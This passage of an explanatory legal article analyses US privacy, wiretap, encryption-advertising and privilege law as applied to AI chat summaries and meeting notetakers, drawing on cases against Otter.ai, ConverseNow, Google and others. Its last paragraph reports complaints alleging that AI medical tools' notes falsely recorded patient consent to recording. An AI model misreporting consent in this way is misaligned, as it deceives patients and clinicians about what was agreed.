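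Judges now disagree about how to apply this to software. Some treat a company as an extension of its customer if it only records and analyses data for that customer. Others ask whether the company is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) adopted this capability test in a case about ConverseNow, whose voice assistant took a woman's pizza order when she thought she was talking only to Domino's. ConverseNow's website and privacy policy counted against it because they described using calls to improve its products.

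### What the AI suits have decided

The same court had used the capability test against Google six months earlier, as Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports. Another California court later did the same in a case against Invoca, a call-analysis company, according to Farley and Saladrigas's *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (2026).

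The case closest to Carol's is against Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. According to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, Justin Brewer, who leads the suit, hadn't signed up for Otter but says it recorded him because someone else on the call was using it. Otter argued that it simply acts for the person who invited it. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that on 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main federal, California and Illinois claims proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, with permission to amend. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Otter's alleged use of conversations to develop its own AI made it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper.

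O'Connell adds that the judge found it plausible that the crime-or-wrong exception applies, so one-party consent may not protect Otter from the federal claim. But O'Connell, a consultant to wealth managers, goes too far in treating the order as a ruling that such companies are liable. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and decides only whether the conduct it describes would break the law, so Otter can still dispute the facts.

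A federal court in Illinois was more favourable to AI services in January 2026. A dental patient had sued over RingCentral, a phone service that transcribes and analyses calls. The Wiretap Act exempts communication services acting in the ordinary course of business, and the court found that the analysis was part of what RingCentral sold. According to Cahoy, a lawyer who defends companies in class actions, the court viewed the use of call data to refine the AI as "at minimum incidental" to the service. The patient hadn't brought a claim under state law.

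| Case | Tool | Where it stood by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambriz v. Google | Voice AI for customer service calls | California claim survived an early challenge |
| Taylor v. ConverseNow | Assistant that takes restaurant orders | California claims survived an early challenge |
| Valencia v. Invoca | Analysis of customer calls | California claim survived an early challenge |
| Lisota v. Heartland Dental | Transcription and analysis of calls | Federal claim dismissed; patient could refile |
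| Thele v. Google | Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed for lack of concrete harm; plaintiffs amended their complaint |
| In re Otter.AI | Meeting notetaker | Main claims proceeding |
| Chamberlain v. Granola | Notetaker that other participants can't see | Pending |

All of these rulings concern whether a case may go ahead. None is a final judgment that an AI company did or didn't eavesdrop.

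### Would Bob have a case?

Bob's biggest problem is that Carol's phone had already received all forty messages when she asked for a summary, whereas ConverseNow and Otter allegedly listened while people were talking. Carol's request looks more like playing back a recording than letting a stranger listen in. It would be easier to sue over a bot that receives each message as someone sends it, unless everyone in the group knew about the bot and kept chatting.

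Section 632 may not help either. Federal judges in California have often held that emails and online messages aren't confidential under that section, because recipients can easily pass them on.

Private Processing gives Meta another defence, because if Meta can't read the messages or train on them, it arguably lacks the capability that made the other companies third parties. Bob could answer that the 1985 case covered mechanical listeners as well as people, and that web searches can carry some of the conversation out of the enclave. The defence would be weaker if Carol mentioned @Meta AI, because Meta can read what she sends and may train on it, although she sends it to Meta herself after Bob's message has arrived.

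Bob would also have to show that something happened to him. According to Inside Class Actions, the court in the case against Google wanted facts about what Gemini had done with the plaintiffs' data, not what it could do. Bob can't see any trace of Carol's summary, and Meta shouldn't have a record of its content. The court also held that the plaintiffs couldn't ask for an order against the features because they could switch them off. That reasoning wouldn't apply to Bob, because he can't change Carol's settings.

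An older case is more encouraging for him. In 2013, a federal judge in California let people who didn't use Gmail sue Google for scanning emails they had sent to Gmail users. She rejected the argument that they had consented just by writing to someone with a Gmail account. But Google was allegedly scanning those emails before they reached the recipient, so the timing problem remains.

Companies take these suits seriously because of the amounts at stake. O'Connell puts damages under the California law at $5,000 per violation. If a court found that an assistant had unlawfully intercepted messages in a group of twenty, and counted one violation for each of the nineteen members who hadn't agreed, a single summary could cost $95,000. No court has awarded anything like this for a chat summary.

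### When is "end-to-end encrypted" a deceptive claim?

If a company misled Bob about its encryption, he doesn't need to prove eavesdropping. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a deception case against Zoom in 2020. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for its video meetings since at least 2016, but it kept keys that could have let it access what people said. Zoom settled without paying a fine. The settlement, which became final in 2021, bans Zoom from misrepresenting its security and requires regular outside assessments. Two of the five commissioners objected that it did too little for Zoom's users. The settlement shows what the FTC considers deceptive, though it isn't a court ruling.

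In 2024, NGL, an app for anonymous messages, agreed to pay $5 million in a case in which the FTC alleged, among other things, that it had falsely advertised that its AI moderation filtered out bullying. In August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned companies including Meta, Apple and Signal that promising end-to-end encryption and then weakening it to satisfy a foreign government could be deceptive.

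WhatsApp's position is better than Zoom's was, because Zoom held the keys whatever its users did, whereas WhatsApp's assistant receives messages only after a member acts. Knodel and colleagues recommend that a company not claim end-to-end encryption without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation. WhatsApp seems to pass this test, since summaries are off until someone turns them on, but it would fail if it turned them on for everyone. The test is not a legal rule, and it gives little protection to Bob, whose messages may reach the assistant because of Carol's settings.

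Specific promises carry more risk than the general one. Meta's statement that nobody, "not even Meta", can read a private AI conversation is hard to reconcile with search queries reaching its ordinary servers in readable form. Whether the statement would mislead a reasonable person probably depends on how clearly the app explains web search. Knodel and colleagues note that the FTC has raised concerns about companies that quietly change their terms to allow AI training on user data.

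### Messages from a lawyer or a doctor

Suppose Bob is also in a dispute with his employer and forwards his lawyer's advice to the group. In the United States, showing it to three friends has probably lost him legal privilege, the right to keep that advice out of court, so Carol's summary makes little difference. The case is harder if Bob is in a private chat with his lawyer and asks an assistant to explain the advice.

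Two American courts reached different results in February 2026 on whether litigants can withhold material they produced with an AI assistant. In United States v. Heppner, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that a criminal defendant couldn't claim privilege over documents he had prepared with Anthropic's Claude and later given to his lawyers. Claude isn't a lawyer, the defendant had used it on his own initiative, and Anthropic's terms gave him no good reason to expect confidentiality. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. That case concerned the protection for material people prepare for a lawsuit, which they normally lose only by letting it reach their opponent, and the judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person.

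Neither case involved an enclave. If Bob mentions @Meta AI, Meta can read and keep the advice he shares, so Heppner is a serious warning. With Private Processing, he could argue that he kept the advice confidential, since no person outside the chat could read it. California law helps a little, since a message there doesn't lose privilege just because people who deliver or store it electronically might have access. But an assistant that explains advice does more than deliver it, and no court seems to have ruled on the point. Some corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start as a precaution, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

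Professional secrecy, by contrast, binds the professional. In France, a doctor or lawyer who reveals a client's secret can face a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. Bob can show his oncologist's message to anyone, including an assistant, and Carol doesn't break the oncologist's duty by summarising it. The oncologist would take a much bigger risk by using an assistant to summarise a chat with Bob.

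The American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors and the companies that work for them, but not patients' friends. Government guidance from 2016 treats a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records as covered even if it doesn't have the decryption key. Treating an enclave more leniently would be hard to justify, because it works on readable text, so a doctor would normally need a contract with its operator before using it for patients' messages.

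Two pending California suits involve AI tools that allegedly recorded medical visits without consent. Farley and Saladrigas report that, according to the complaints, the tools' notes falsely stated that the patients had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.
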